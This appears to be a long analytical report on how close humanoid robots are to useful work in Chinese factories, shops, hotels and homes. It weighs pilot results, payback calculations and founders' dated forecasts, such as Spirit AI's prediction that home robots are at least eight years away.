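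Agibot's set-up times are more informative. The company needed about four months to get its first workstation running, then one to two weeks for each copy. Luo Jianlan, its chief scientist, wants companies to track this kind of decline from site to site, although copying a workstation is much easier than teaching a robot a new job. A factory with 20 identical stations can reasonably accept one slow start, but a small workshop with 20 different stations might have to wait four months for each.

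Agibot had built 15,000 robots by June, so it could easily supply more than eight to a customer that wanted them. Its head of supply chain, Zhan Kun, said the main obstacle to wider adoption was finding enough jobs where the robots make commercial sense.

CATL also uses a robot from Galbot, a competitor of Spirit AI. The Galbot S1 carries materials and picks out components in CATL's battery plants, according to Monika (2026), in *CATL, Galbot partner to scale embodied AI robots for industrial deployment*. It can lift 50 kilograms with its two arms and run for eight hours, but its positioning is accurate only to within centimetres, which is enough for moving a crate but not for inserting a plug. So even though CATL has a stake in one "general" robot, it is choosing different machines for different jobs.

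Other Chinese companies report good results on equally narrow tasks. Aitu, which makes sewing technology, is testing robots that separate pieces of fabric, another soft material that conventional machines handle badly. The robots succeed 97% of the time with one type of garment and fabric, according to Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026). Aitu's general manager, Lou Lingtong, admits they can't run a whole production process without people.

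Xinhua also reports that PIABOT Robotics' G2 robot completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours at an electronics factory without an error. Its true failure rate is therefore probably below about one in 760, unless the company picked its best day. On another line, the G2 cut the time for tapping holes in seat-belt parts from 18 seconds to as little as 12.9, which would raise output by 40%. Robots can therefore be faster than people at some jobs, especially short, repetitive ones.

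Humanoids are no further along outside China in the cases these sources cover. Airbus agreed in 2026 to buy Walker S2 humanoids from the Chinese company UBTech for aircraft assembly, but MERICS's *UBTech*, an analysis from a German research institute, describes the company's partnerships with large firms as pilots and concept tests. According to Caixin, BMW and Mercedes-Benz have tried humanoids mainly on simple, repetitive tasks. Caixin also cites reports that Tesla delayed its plan to put thousands of its own humanoids into factories because of problems with the robots' hands.

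### What Reuters found

Most humanoids in China are much less useful than these examples suggest. For a Reuters investigation published on 27 August 2026, *China's Humanoid Robots Aren't Smart Enough to Take Your Job*, Chen, Baptista and Park (2026) drew on 40 interviews, visits to factories and training centres, and hundreds of company filings and government purchasing records. They concluded that the robots lack the intelligence for general-purpose work. In the full text, carried by the news site Sigmalive, they described the robots as "too slow and error-prone for most industrial work".

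The reporters visited a centre in Liuzhou where people produce training data by steering more than 100 UBTech humanoids through jobs such as sorting crates and packing noodles. They watched one robot struggle to carry crates. A staff member said the robots managed simple tasks at only 20% of a person's speed or output, but might catch up in two or three years.

Researchers and executives told Reuters that a robot trained at one workstation may fail when someone changes the lighting, the angle or the surface. Jia Baoxiong, of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, said the difficulty has moved from the last ten centimetres of a movement to the last centimetre or even millimetre. An error of a centimetre often doesn't matter when a robot handles a cup, but nearly all the difficulty of handling a screw or a connector is in that last part.

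Car makers, supposedly among the best customers for humanoids, already have better machines for most jobs. Xiaomi has automated 91% of the assembly process at its electric car plant in Beijing, where more than 700 industrial robots build the car bodies, while it is still training humanoids to install nuts. Geely tested UBTech's humanoids at its Zeekr factory in Ningbo, but told Reuters that robotic arms and automated vehicles "handle all key tasks on the active assembly line". Rachel Tan, who runs the Shenzhen Robotics Association, said that conventional arms usually beat humanoids on uptime and reliability, the measures factory managers care about.

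Reuters also found that much of the demand comes from the state. Chinese governments at all levels spent at least $230 million on humanoids and related items in the first half of 2026, up from $62 million a year earlier. A local government's purchase of robots for a training centre doesn't show that the robots can do a job at a profit.

Shipment data suggest the same. Gasgoo's *With Bolt's Record Broken, Why Are Humanoid Robots Still Struggling* (2026) cites figures from the research firm Counterpoint showing that companies shipped more than 22,000 humanoids worldwide in the first half of 2026. Manufacturing received 12.8% of them and warehouses and logistics 4.9%, roughly 3,900 robots combined, compared with about 7,400 for entertainment.

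The results from Liuzhou and the Moz1 don't contradict each other. Robots at Liuzhou are taught many tasks, so the 20% figure is probably lower than the same robots would reach after months at a single station. CATL's figures come from one task that Spirit AI and its customer chose because it suited the robot. The investigation is a better guide to humanoids in general, while CATL's figures show what a good robot can do in a well-chosen job. Gao promised only an "initial window" for industry. A few dozen successful stations would fulfill that promise, but they would not amount to the mass market that investors are paying for.

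### When would a robot pay for itself?

Being slower than a person doesn't rule a robot out, because it can work longer hours. The payback time in years is:

T = P / (e × s × W − C)

*P* is the robot's price, *e* is its hourly output as a share of a worker's, *s* is the number of eight-hour shifts it works each day, *W* is the annual cost of employing one worker, and *C* is the robot's annual running cost.

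The price used here is that of the Kuavo, a full-size humanoid from Leju Robotics that sold for about $46,000 on average in 2025, according to the Reuters figures in Sigmalive. The other two costs are assumptions: 100,000 yuan (about $14,500) a year for a Chinese factory worker, including the employer's contributions, and 10% of the robot's price a year for maintenance and power.

The lowest speed in the table comes from Liuzhou. *Humanoid robots only half as efficient as humans* (Ngo, 2026) reports that UBTech puts its Walker S2 at 30–50% of human productivity, and only in tasks such as stacking boxes and quality control. The 80% is a level that Kelvin Lau, an analyst at Daiwa Capital Markets, thinks might be enough for factories, since robots take no breaks or holidays (*Robots only half as efficient as humans, says leading Chinese producer*, The Irish Times, 2026). The last row is the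 pace that CATL reports for the Moz1.

| Hourly output compared with a worker | Payback with one shift a day | Payback with three shifts a day |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Never | 11.2 years |
| 30% | Never | 5.4 years |
| 50% | 17.4 years | 2.7 years |
| 80% | 6.6 years | 1.5 years |
| 100% | 4.6 years | 1.2 years |

Lau's 80% is enough only if the robot works nearly all the time. With three shifts, it would pay for itself in about 18 months, which matches Aitu's estimate for its sewing robots. With one shift, the factory might well have to replace the robot before recovering its cost.

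The three-shift column also assumes that the robot works without supervision. If one worker on each shift looked after four robots, each robot would cost about $10,900 more a year. A robot as fast as a person would still pay for itself in 1.6 years, but one at half the speed would take 7.3 years instead of 2.7. Reliability therefore matters most for slow robots, because the wages for supervising them would use up most of what they save.

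A higher price similarly weakens the financial case. UBTech earned $122 million from humanoids in 2025 and shipped 1,079 full-size ones, which works out to about $113,000 each, though some of that money may have been for software and other equipment. At that price, with running costs scaled in proportion, an unsupervised robot that matched a worker over three shifts would take 3.5 years to pay for itself, and one working at half the speed would take nearly 11 years.

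The wage is the least certain number. A half-speed Kuavo working three shifts unsupervised would pay for itself within two years if each worker cost at least $18,400 a year, so robots should make financial sense sooner in richer countries and in dangerous or skilled jobs. China's State Grid, for example, plans to spend $1 billion on humanoids, two-armed robots and robot dogs to maintain and inspect its network. State media put the expected labour saving at $74,000 to $119,000 per robot each year. If the plan achieves that, even a $113,000 machine would pay for itself in less than two years.

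Buyers also have a reason to wait. The Kuavo's average price fell 26% in 2025, and Morgan Stanley expects humanoid prices in general to drop another 15% in 2026. If the robots also get faster, a factory that buys next year may get a much better bargain than one that buys now.

### The next stage: shops

Humanoids are already common in service jobs. About 19% of the shipments Counterpoint counted went to service and guidance, slightly more than to factories and warehouses combined. This doesn't contradict the order Gao predicts, because his forecast for commercial services is about robots doing simple physical tasks, and a robot that greets visitors and shows them the way hardly needs to use its hands.

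Galbot already has robots working in pharmacies in more than two dozen Chinese cities. When an online order arrives, the robot rolls to the right shelf, finds the product with its cameras and takes it with a gripper or a suction cup. It chooses from 5,000 to 6,000 products, and each pick takes about a minute. Galbot told Reuters that more than 95% of attempts succeed, and that most failures are bad grips rather than wrong products. The difference matters because the wrong medicine could hurt someone, while a bad grip only causes a short delay.

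This pharmacy work is warehouse work inside a shop. The shelves don't move, the order arrives as data, and the robot doesn't have to deal with customers. How controlled the job is seems to matter more than whether it's done in a factory or a shop. Galbot hasn't timed its robots against staff, but thinks longer hours could make up for slower picking. That may not be true at a small pharmacy that gets few orders at night.

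Spirit AI's robot for this market is the Moz2. The company wants it to stock shelves, deliver to hotel rooms, inspect buildings and guide visitors around exhibitions, according to Gasgoo's *Spirit AI Commercial Service Robot Moz2 Makes Public Debut* (2026). Customers can attach a delivery tray or an inspection module to its magnetic mounting points. The robot's structure matches that of uDAS, the equipment Spirit AI uses to record people at work, so the recorded movements should need less conversion before the robot can use them.

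Spirit AI is sensible to test first how people get on with the Moz2, because shoppers behave less predictably than factory staff. Shoppers leave trolleys in the aisle, put goods back on the wrong shelf, and have no training in what to do when a robot stops. A supermarket also changes its products and displays all the time, while CATL can tell Spirit AI in advance when a new battery pack is coming. For some of the planned jobs, the Moz2 will compete with simpler robots, as in factories, since wheeled robots without arms can already carry a toothbrush to a hotel room.

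Ace Robotics is more ambitious and plans to bring its robots to 1,000 stores. Founded in July 2025 and backed by Ant Group and the AI company SenseTime, it raised more than $100 million in the first half of 2026, according to a Reuters report on the website of the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd. One robot per store at the Kuavo's price would cost $46 million, nearly half of that sum, before installation, repairs or research. The plan probably depends on cheaper robots, stores that pay for them, or another round of investment.

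### The case for hotels

Yang Fengyu, the founder of the robot company Unix AI, thinks hotels are a better starting point than factories. In a 2025 interview that KrASIA published in English, he said a hotel robot can work behind a closed door at its own pace, and a mistake in an empty room does little harm. Factories often restrict recording to protect their secrets, while hotels let Unix AI use data from cleaning to improve its models. This restriction may affect Spirit AI less because its main industrial customers are also its investors.

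Yang sells robots to hotels, so he has an obvious interest, but he is right that hotels demand less speed and precision than a production line. The difficulty with hotels is their variety. At the 2025 World Humanoid Robot Games, his robot had practised on doors 75 to 80 centimetres wide but had to close one that was a metre wide, and its two-armed method no longer worked. The team recorded new movements overnight, and the robot succeeded the next morning. A hotel chain with several kinds of door would need a robot that adapts without a team of engineers, or at least one that needs their help only once per hotel.

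Cheaper robots help Yang's case. Unix AI sold its second-generation robot for 88,000 yuan ($12,300), about a quarter of the Kuavo's price. Under the same assumptions about wages and running costs, Unix AI's robot working at 30% of a cleaner's speed would pay for itself in just under four years with one shift a day, or in about 20 months with two.

But a hotel can't easily give a robot two shifts of cleaning. Staff have to get most rooms ready between morning checkout and afternoon check-in, so a slow robot can't catch up by working through the night. A hotel could pay for several robots to work at once, or give one robot other jobs for the rest of the day. Gao's date of autumn 2028 is easy to believe for delivering towels or fetching boxes from a known shelf. Robots that can clean whole rooms at a price and speed hotels would accept will probably arrive later.

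## Why might homes take at least eight years?

Family homes aren't standardized, whereas a hotel chain can fit the same doors and beds in every building. Reuters reported in September 2026 that deploying robots in homes could take at least eight years, until September 2034 or later. *Spirit AI founder sees robot brain breakthrough by 2027* gives only one reason, that model development "faces a data bottleneck". Neither Gao Yang nor Reuters published a calculation behind the estimate.

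The estimate probably reflects several differences between homes and factories. Homes differ from one another more than factories do, and odd situations come up in them all the time, so a robot brain needs much more varied data. There is no technician in the house when the robot fails, and children, pets and stairs make some failures dangerous. Families also pay less than firms, so a company can't afford to send engineers to adapt the robot to each home.

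### Robots in homes they have never seen

Figure's *Helix 02 Living Room Tidy* explains that living rooms are hard for robots because objects can be anywhere, furniture leaves only narrow paths, and pillows and towels change shape. But robots now cope with unfamiliar homes better than this suggests.

Black and colleagues tested π0.5 on wheeled robots with arms, in homes that were absent from its training data. The robots had to put away dishes, wipe up spills, make beds and clear bedroom floors. The web commentary *Section 6 · what the recipe buys* points out that the main test covered only three homes, which isn't enough to show that π0.5 can work anywhere. Still, earlier models would have achieved almost nothing in an unfamiliar kitchen.

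In its cleaning tests, π0.5 completed 83% of the individual steps, such as moving one plate to the sink. At that rate, a job with four steps would still go wrong about half the time. When told to put particular objects of unfamiliar kinds into a drawer, the model succeeded with 94% of them. It had learned from only about 400 hours of recordings made with the type of robot in the test, plus a lot of data from other sources.

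Physical Intelligence has since tried a newer model on more varied requests. *π0.7*, by Ai, Amin and colleagues, reports a test with 14 sequences of three to six instructions, in four kitchens and two bedrooms the model had never seen. The model followed far more of the instructions correctly than π0.5 did.

Adcock (2026), Figure's chief executive, announced the largest home test a few hours after Gao spoke to Reuters. He said the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and tested its robots in them without any new training. The robots did three chores: collecting 13 to 15 toys in a basket, folding towels, and making a bed. They had practised these chores elsewhere, but the rooms, toys, towels and bedding were all new, according to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*.

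The Helix 2.5 model succeeded in 237 of 420 trials (56%) in a blind evaluation, according to 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026). A trial counted as a failure if the robot put away only 12 of 13 toys, or if a person had to stop it for safety reasons. A version without pretraining on Index, Figure's collection of recordings of people, had a 9% success rate.

Figure also compared Helix 2.5 with its previous model, which was trained on data recorded where it would work. The two succeeded about equally often, although the older model had used twice as much data for the chores. π0.5 had likewise done about as well as a version trained in the test homes. Unfamiliar surroundings therefore probably explain only a small part of the remaining failures, and making a bed is hard for these robots even in a bedroom they know.

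This weakens the claim that differences between homes will hold robots back until 2034, at least for chores they have practised. But Figure chose the three chores and ran the test itself. Nobody has independently tested its robots in homes, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026). A robot that could do only these three chores would also leave most of the housework to the family.

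### Situations that hardly ever happen

A few hundred trials can show how a robot copes with ordinary differences between homes, but they reveal little about rare events. Suppose a family gives its robot ten chores a day, and once in every 10,000 chores a toddler reaches into the toy basket just as the robot drops something in. One family would see this every two or three years, but a company with robots in 10,000 such homes would face it about ten times a day. The chance of seeing it even once in 420 trials would be only about 4%.

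Homes produce many unusual situations, such as a cat asleep under the quilt, and a robot has to do something harmless in nearly all of them. This is the best version of the argument that home robots need more data. Recordings from a hundred homes may be enough to teach a robot how beds vary, but not what to do about the cat. X Square Robot, a company in Shenzhen, trained its Wall-B model on data from more than 100 households because, it argues, robots need to learn from pets and clutter.

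Failures in rare situations can also be serious. If one in a hundred of those encounters with a toddler ended in an injury, the company with 10,000 robots would hurt a child every ten days. Figure's test gives little indication of how common dangerous failures are, because its overall score counts nearly hitting someone the same as leaving a toy on the floor. The test homes also varied less than family homes in general, some of which have stairs that a wheeled robot like Spirit AI's Moz1 can't climb.

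### Who helps when the robot gets stuck?

Instead of the technician, companies can use a person who takes over the robot remotely, as X Square was already doing in the spring of 2026. People in Shenzhen could book a three-hour cleaning shift by a robot and a professional human cleaner for 149 yuan ($21.90) through the Chinese services platform 58.com. Reuters reported from the launch of Wall-B that the robots had been to more than 50 households by April.

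Customers mostly found the robot slow and clumsy. Wang Qian, X Square's chief executive, admitted that it sometimes put slippers in the kitchen or stopped halfway through wiping a table to "think". When it couldn't finish a task, an employee stepped in remotely. Reuters didn't report how often employees had to do this, and the cleaner could presumably deal with anything the robot left undone. So the service shows that families will let a robot into their homes, but not how much work the robot saves them.

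The American-Norwegian company 1X offers a similar arrangement without the cleaner. Its humanoid, NEO, costs $20,000 to buy or $499 a month to rent, and can do some basic tasks by itself. For unfamiliar or complicated tasks, the owner can schedule a session with a remote expert (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). This raises privacy concerns, since a stranger can see into the home (Mielnik, 2026, *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*).

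The amount of remote help affects both whether the robot counts as autonomous and whether the business can make money. Assuming an operator costs $15 an hour, NEO's monthly fee would pay for about 33 hours of an operator's time, or just over an hour a day, with nothing left to cover the robot. If an operator has to work whenever the robot does, the family is paying for a remote human cleaner. The company makes money only if the robot does most of the work unaided, or if one operator can look after many robots.

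Owners may eventually be able to provide some of this help. Ai and colleagues talked their robot through loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, a job it had never been taught, by telling it to grasp the handle, open the fryer, pick up the potato and so on. They then used these spoken instructions to train the part of the model that chooses the next step, so nobody had to steer the robot's arms. Afterwards the robot could do the job on its own almost as well as with a coach. This would suit homes well, because most people can explain how their air fryer works without knowing how to operate a robot by remote control.

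### What had reached homes by December 2026

1X was taking orders for NEO and planned to start US deliveries before the end of 2026. Subscribers would get theirs later, and deliveries to other countries would start in 2027. Salvador treats these as company plans, not as evidence that many homes have the robot. In October the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра wrote that NEO was on sale but that an operator in a virtual reality headset controlled it.

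Figure had built more than 1,000 Figure 03 humanoids by November, but Adcock described well over a thousand robots as being on the company's campus, not in customers' homes. Figure had planned to begin home tests in 2025, according to The Decoder. *Figure's General Purpose Robot* later laid out a plan to put a small number of robots to work in homes in 2026, mainly to measure how often a person needs to intervene, and to run larger trials in 2027 and 2028.

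Tesla began producing its Optimus humanoid in California in October, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, said shipments to customers could be ready in 2027 (Owens, 2026, *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*). Those customers may not be households.

Videos make home robots look more common and more independent than they are. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked how six companies labelled ten of their robot videos. Only Figure stated that its robot was acting autonomously, in three videos. Five videos gave no indication either way, and none identified moments when a person was steering.

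### What would a family pay?

A robot is worth less to a family than to a factory mainly because it has less work to do in a home. If X Square's price is a fair guide, an hour of cleaning in Shenzhen costs about 50 yuan, so a robot that replaced two hours of cleaning a day would save a family about 36,000 yuan a year. A factory robot that did one worker's job on each of three shifts would save around 300,000 yuan a year, assuming each worker costs 100,000 yuan a year.

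At NEO's price of $20,000, or about 138,000 yuan, the home robot would take nearly four years to pay for itself, not counting repairs and electricity. Even that assumes the robot does everything a cleaner does and the family would otherwise pay for two hours of cleaning every day, which few families do. A robot would pay for itself sooner in countries where cleaners earn more, so Chinese families may not be the first to find one worth the money.

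Speed, however, matters less in a home than in a factory. Figure's robot took about a minute and a half to tidy a room but more than five minutes to fold four towels, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026). A laundry business couldn't use a robot that slow, but a family that is out all day might not mind, as long as the towels are folded when they get back and nobody has had to watch.

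Prices are also falling. Koetsier (2026) reports in *Figure CEO Brett Adcock* that, according to Figure, the Figure 03 costs 90% less than its predecessor. If home robot prices fall by that much, cost will no longer be much of a reason to wait until 2034.

### What does "home use" mean?

Whether eight years is a sensible estimate depends on what the robot has to do when it gets there.

| Kind of home use | Position in December 2026 | Does "at least eight years" fit? |
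|---|---|---|
| Early adopters with remote help | Small paid trials, and robots on sale | No, it has already started |
| A few chores without help | 56% success at three chores in Figure's test | Probably too long |
| A general household helper | No robot is close | Yes |

Gao most likely meant a general helper that an ordinary family would buy. He can't have meant early adopters, since X Square's robots were cleaning homes in his own country five months before the interview. A general helper also fits his 2025 prediction that robots would succeed 70–80% of the time at almost anything by about 2029. Such a robot would still fail 20–30% of the time, so the years from 2029 to 2034 would be for making it dependable, safe and affordable.

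For a few chores, a rough calculation is possible. Helix 2.5 failed 44% of the time in September 2026. How long it takes to bring this down to 1% depends on how quickly failures halve:

| Time for the failure rate to halve | Date when it reaches 1% |
|---|---|
| 6 months | mid-2029 |
| 12 months | early 2032 |
| 15 months | mid-2033 |
| 18 months | late 2034 |

The lowest failure rate on the Table30 benchmark has recently taken roughly fifteen months to halve. Anyone who expected about this pace to continue, and homes to require 99% success, would forecast a date close to Gao's. There is no sign that he calculated it this way, and progress on practised tabletop tasks may be a poor guide to progress in bedrooms.

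But folding towels doesn't need 99% success. If families would accept one failure in ten at harmless chores, robots improving at the same pace would reach that success rate by about mid-2029. Robots that do a few safe chores unaided will probably be on sale, for people willing to pay, well before 2034.

### What could make it sooner

The growth of data is the most direct challenge to an estimate based on a data bottleneck. In September, Figure's Index was taking in about 35 minutes of recordings every second. By early November it was taking in 81 minutes every second, according to Koetsier, or about 117,000 hours a day. At that rate, Index would collect the million hours Spirit AI hoped to have by the end of the year in nine days. Figure also has access to many homes for this work. Its *Project Go-Big* describes a partnership with the property company Brookfield, which owns more than 100,000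 of them.

Recordings of people are usually less useful than recordings of robots, but the jump from 9% to 56% shows that they can help a lot. Figure trained four models on amounts of Index data that differed by up to eightfold. The error in predicting the robot's next movement fell smoothly with each doubling of the data. Figure could predict the largest model's error before training it, but it hasn't shown that success in homes will rise as smoothly.

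Robots already in homes could record the rare situations that paid recordings miss. Ai and colleagues trained π0.7 partly on earlier robots' attempts, including failures, with labels for speed, quality and mistakes. When they left out the attempts recorded during testing, the model did worse at folding laundry, making espresso and building boxes. This suggests a clumsy home robot can produce useful training data even when it fails. A remote operator who rescues it adds an example of how to recover. Companies that put imperfect robots into homes first may therefore improve their robots fastest, provided families tolerate them.

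Gao himself described progress as "extremely fast". When he helped found Spirit AI, a robot could do only one isolated task well, such as pouring water. By 2026 its robots could move around a large space and carry out long sequences of tasks. Eight years is more than twice the company's age at the time of the interview.

### What could make it later

Hands may improve more slowly than robot brains. Wang Qian says an error of 0.1 millimetres can ruin a manipulation task. Both 1X and Figure introduced new hands in 2026. The hands on 1X's NEO have tendons, touch sensors and some protection against water, but *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) concludes that the robot still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores. A hand for housework also has to survive years of hot water, grease and knocks, and no company can have tested a new design for that long.

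Legal responsibility for accidents could delay sales even if the robots work well. Robert Gruendel, who used to run product safety at Figure, took the company to court in November 2025. He alleges that he lost his job after warning that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. Figure denies the allegations and says it fired him for poor performance. The case has not yet gone to trial. Whoever is right, a robot that can lift a full laundry basket is strong enough to hurt someone, and homes lack the fences and trained staff that protect factory workers.

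Adcock, who is much more optimistic than Gao, also expects a gap between what robots can do and what families can buy. In November 2026 he hoped that a Figure robot would be able to do several hours of chores in any home within six months, though he wouldn't promise it. He said consumer sales would come only after the company had proved the robot safe and reliable, and that families would probably lease it.

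## How does the forecast compare with others, and how much weight can it bear?

Brett Adcock and Gao Yang disagree less about home robots than their dates suggest, because Adcock was talking about what a robot will be able to do and Gao about when families will have one. Most of the dated forecasts for robot brains are also hard to compare, because they often use similar words for different events.

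| Who | When they spoke | Event | Date | Speaker's interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao Yang, Spirit AI | September 2026 | GPT-3 milestone | By mid-2027 | Co-founder; the company has raised over $670 million |
| Han Fengtao, Spirit AI | August 2026 | ChatGPT moment | By August 2029 | Chief executive of the same company |
| Wang Xiaogang, Ace Robotics | August 2026 | ChatGPT moment | End of 2027 | Chairman; wants a stock market listing soon |
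| Wang He, Galbot | August 2026 | ChatGPT moment | By 2028 | Founder; raised $362 million in March |
| Wang Xingxing, Unitree | August 2026 | ChatGPT moment | 2028–2029 at the fastest, 2031–2036 at the slowest | Founder; the company had listed the day before |
| Wang Xingxing, Unitree | October 2026 | ChatGPT moment | Late 2027 to late 2028 | The same |
| Brett Adcock, Figure | November 2026 | Several hours of chores in any home | May 2027 (a hope) | Chief executive |
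| Rodney Brooks | January 2018 | Dexterous robot hands generally available | 2030 at the earliest | Has his own robot company |

The forecasts by Spirit AI's two founders are consistent with each other. Gao's date is for a robotics equivalent of GPT-3, and Han's is for an equivalent of ChatGPT about two years later, which is close to the thirty months between the real models. Han's forecast comes second-hand, from AInauten's summary of a Bloomberg interview, and "within three years" allows for an earlier date.

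Wang Xiaogang's forecast is harder to reconcile with them. He told Chen (2026) in a Reuters interview that the ChatGPT moment would come by the end of 2027. If Gao is also right, robots will go from their GPT-3 moment to their ChatGPT moment in six months, five times faster than language models did. Wang Xiaogang gave no success rate, so by "ChatGPT moment" he may mean something closer to Gao's milestone. He also expects broad commercial use to take another four to five years, until 2031 or 2032, which is compatible with Gao's later date for homes.

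The clearest conflict is between Wang Xingxing and Wang He, who define the breakthrough in nearly the same way and spoke at the same conference. TechCentral, which carried the Reuters report, quotes Wang He as expecting it "by 2028". Wang Xingxing's most optimistic case starts in August 2028 and his slowest ends in 2036. Both men run large humanoid companies and know the published results, yet their dates for the same event differ by up to eight years. That gap is a better guide to the uncertainty than either date.

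Leading American companies tend to forecast products instead. Elon Musk, for example, has suggested that Tesla could be ready to ship its humanoid to customers in 2027, but we can infer little from this about what the robot will be able to do. *China's Humanoid Robot Boom, Part III* (Lucia, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thinks a ChatGPT moment for robots could be a few years away, a forecast too vague to check. Generalist AI's admirers think the GPT-3 moment already arrived, in August 2026.

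Brooks's date comes from a list of predictions he published on 1 January 2018. He also expected that a robot able to get around almost any American home would not be an affordable product before 2035. That is within a year or so of Gao's earliest date for homes, although Brooks's robot only has to move around the home, not do housework. Neither of Brooks's dates rules out Gao's GPT-3 milestone, which requires only reasonable attempts.

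### Has Spirit AI's date moved?

Spirit AI's main forecast has kept the same date so far, unlike forecasts for technologies that always seem to be the same number of years away. In 2025 Gao told KrASIA that robots would reach a GPT-3.5-like phase in four years, which meant 2029. A year later Han said three years, which is still 2029.

There is weaker evidence of an earlier forecast for GPT-3 itself. According to a profile from about spring 2026 on aifun.cc, an online directory of AI companies, Spirit AI expected to reach "GPT-3 level" between the end of 2026 and the middle of 2027. The profile gives no speaker or source. It also describes a plan to sell at least 100,000 robots within a year, but Spirit AI had only several hundred at work in China that August, so the profile isn't a reliable guide to what the company was promising. If the company did give that window, Gao had dropped the end-of-2026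 date by September and kept the mid-2027 one, which would be a slight retreat but not a missed deadline.

Gao's forecast date has changed less than his plan for reaching it. In the 2025 interview he said large-scale data collection didn't make much sense yet, partly because changes in robot hardware would make the recordings less useful. At the time, over 95% of Spirit AI's training data came from the internet. By February 2026 the company was aiming for a million hours of recordings. Using wearable equipment partly resolves his concern about hardware, because the recordings don't come from any particular robot. But he had also said that "massive data collection isn't necessary" with Spirit AI's algorithm, so the company evidently changed its mind about that.

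Gao was similarly cautious about world models, which he called expensive and not yet critical. He expected Spirit AI to need them eventually, but thought full deployment was "still a ways off". Less than a year later, Spirit v1.6 included a world model. Changing plans quickly is good in a young field, but Gao kept the 2029 date when both the amount of data and the design changed, which suggests he hadn't calculated it from either.

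Han has made predictions that are easier to score. In 2025, a KrASIA interviewer reminded him that one investor thought it was too early for general-purpose humanoids, and that a report from the investment firm Coatue had suggested there might never be a ChatGPT moment for robots. Han replied that these investors would change their minds by the end of the year.

Investors in general did become far keener. Yicai's *China's Embodied AI Financing Jumps Five Times to Nearly USD14 Billion* (2026) reports 93.5 billion yuan of financing in the first half of 2026, which implies roughly 19 billion a year earlier. Zhang and Xing, in *Spirit AI Secures Nearly CNY 2 Billion in Funding*, cite a government research academy's total of 73.5 billion for the whole of 2025. The two counts probably aren't comparable, because the academy counted over 740 deals in 2025, while Yicai's source counted 322 in the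 first half of 2026 and fewer than half as many a year earlier. If they were comparable, investors would have put in about 55 billion yuan in the second half of 2025, nearly three times as much as in the first, and Han's timing would have been excellent. Han was right about the direction, but these totals don't show whether those particular sceptics changed their minds.

Han's forecast about narrow commercial uses looks even better. He gave them two to three years, and by December 2025 CATL, which is also an investor, had a Spirit AI robot testing battery packs. Han had also said that car factories were poor customers because they had already automated the easy work, and Reuters's investigation of Chinese factories in August 2026 supported this. He thought battery plants made more sense, and CATL's use of the robot supports that view.

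### Other founders' dates

In March 2026, Wang Xiaogang thought the ChatGPT moment for robots was about two years away, according to CnTechPost's *SenseTime co-founder predicts robot 'ChatGPT moment' still 2 years away* (2026). By August, his expected date had moved about three months earlier. He put the industry's accumulated data at roughly 100,000 hours both times, so growth in that figure, his own measure of the bottleneck, can't explain the change. Spirit AI alone had claimed twice that amount in February.

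Wang Xingxing has moved around much more:

- **August 2025:** within five years at the latest, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Another report that year had him saying one or two years.
- **July 2026:** two to five years, from Irving Chen, a senior Unitree executive, in KrASIA's *China's Unitree says "GPT moment" for robots remains years away* (2026).
- **20 August 2026:** two to three years at the fastest, five to ten at the slowest.
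- **Mid-October 2026:** possibly a year or two, according to China Daily's *Unitree chief says humanoid AI's 'ChatGPT moment' arriving in 1-2 yrs* (2026).

In August he had said the wait could last until 2036. Eight weeks later he said his biggest mistake of the past decade was "not believing in AI enough", and gave OpenAI's GPT-6 as his reason for optimism. Unitree was trying the model on all kinds of robots, and he called the results very good. GPT-6 may well have justified the change, but if one new language model can bring the date forward this much, another disappointing year could presumably push it back.

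### What founders gain from an early date

Gao says he has pitched Spirit AI to between 100 and 200 investors. Those investors have made money from language models, and Yicai lists progress in language models among the reasons for the financing boom, along with hopes of stock market listings. Comparing robot models to GPT models therefore suits this audience. Forecasting a breakthrough nine months away is also useful for fundraising, because the breakthrough is close enough to excite investors but still needs funding.

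Wang Xiaogang has a similar interest. He told Chen that Ace Robotics wants to list "as early as permitted". Chinese rules typically require at least three fiscal years of operation, and Ace was founded in July 2025, so a breakthrough at the end of 2027 would come shortly before the company could hope to list. He may sincerely believe in the date, but it also suits his company's plans.

Wang Xingxing's August forecast is the hardest to explain by self-interest. Unitree had just raised $900 million, and its shares had soared on their first day of trading, when he told a conference that the breakthrough might take ten years. Georg Stieler, a robotics consultant, called him "notably sober" compared with the mood around him. The shares fell about 19% on the day of the speech, but big first-day gains and quick falls are common in China, so the speech may not have been the cause. Still, a founder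 who has already raised the money risks less by being careful, and the head of a listed company has more reason to be.

Some of what Gao said doesn't help him sell shares in Spirit AI. Homes are the largest market for robots, and he said robots were at least eight years away from entering them. He also volunteered that his robots struggle with bottle caps. These admissions make the rest of the interview more believable, although modest expectations about homes do a company little harm if it plans to sell to factories and hotels first.

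Incentives probably affect whether Spirit AI declares success more than they affect the forecast date. Gao's milestone has no success rate attached, so the company could easily declare it reached on time. An independent test would be much better evidence. Jiang Han, a researcher at the Pangoal Institution in China, suggests assessing the industrial part of the timetable by looking at repeat orders and how soon customers recover their costs. Repeat orders are harder to exaggerate than a demonstration, because a factory is unlikely to buy more robots if the first batch didn't work. Lucia found that large repeat orders were still rare in September 2026.

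### What founders know

Gao Yang can see Spirit AI's unreleased models, the tasks they fail at, and how fast usable recordings are coming in, which outsiders can't. This knowledge is most valuable over short periods, and nobody has a comparable view eight years ahead. Spirit AI released v1.5 in January 2026, had v1.6 on a leaderboard by June and has since released v1.8. When Gao spoke in September, he had probably seen early results from the next model, and mid-2027 is likely to be only one or two releases after v1.8. According to 吴 and colleagues, Gao Jiyang of Galaxea told the August conference that a marked improvement arrives somewhere in the world about every three months. At that pace, Gao Yang was forecasting about three improvements ahead.

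Gao probably also hears informed opinions from outside China. Han mentioned in 2025 that the same professor had advised Gao and two founders of Physical Intelligence, whose models many Chinese companies try to beat.

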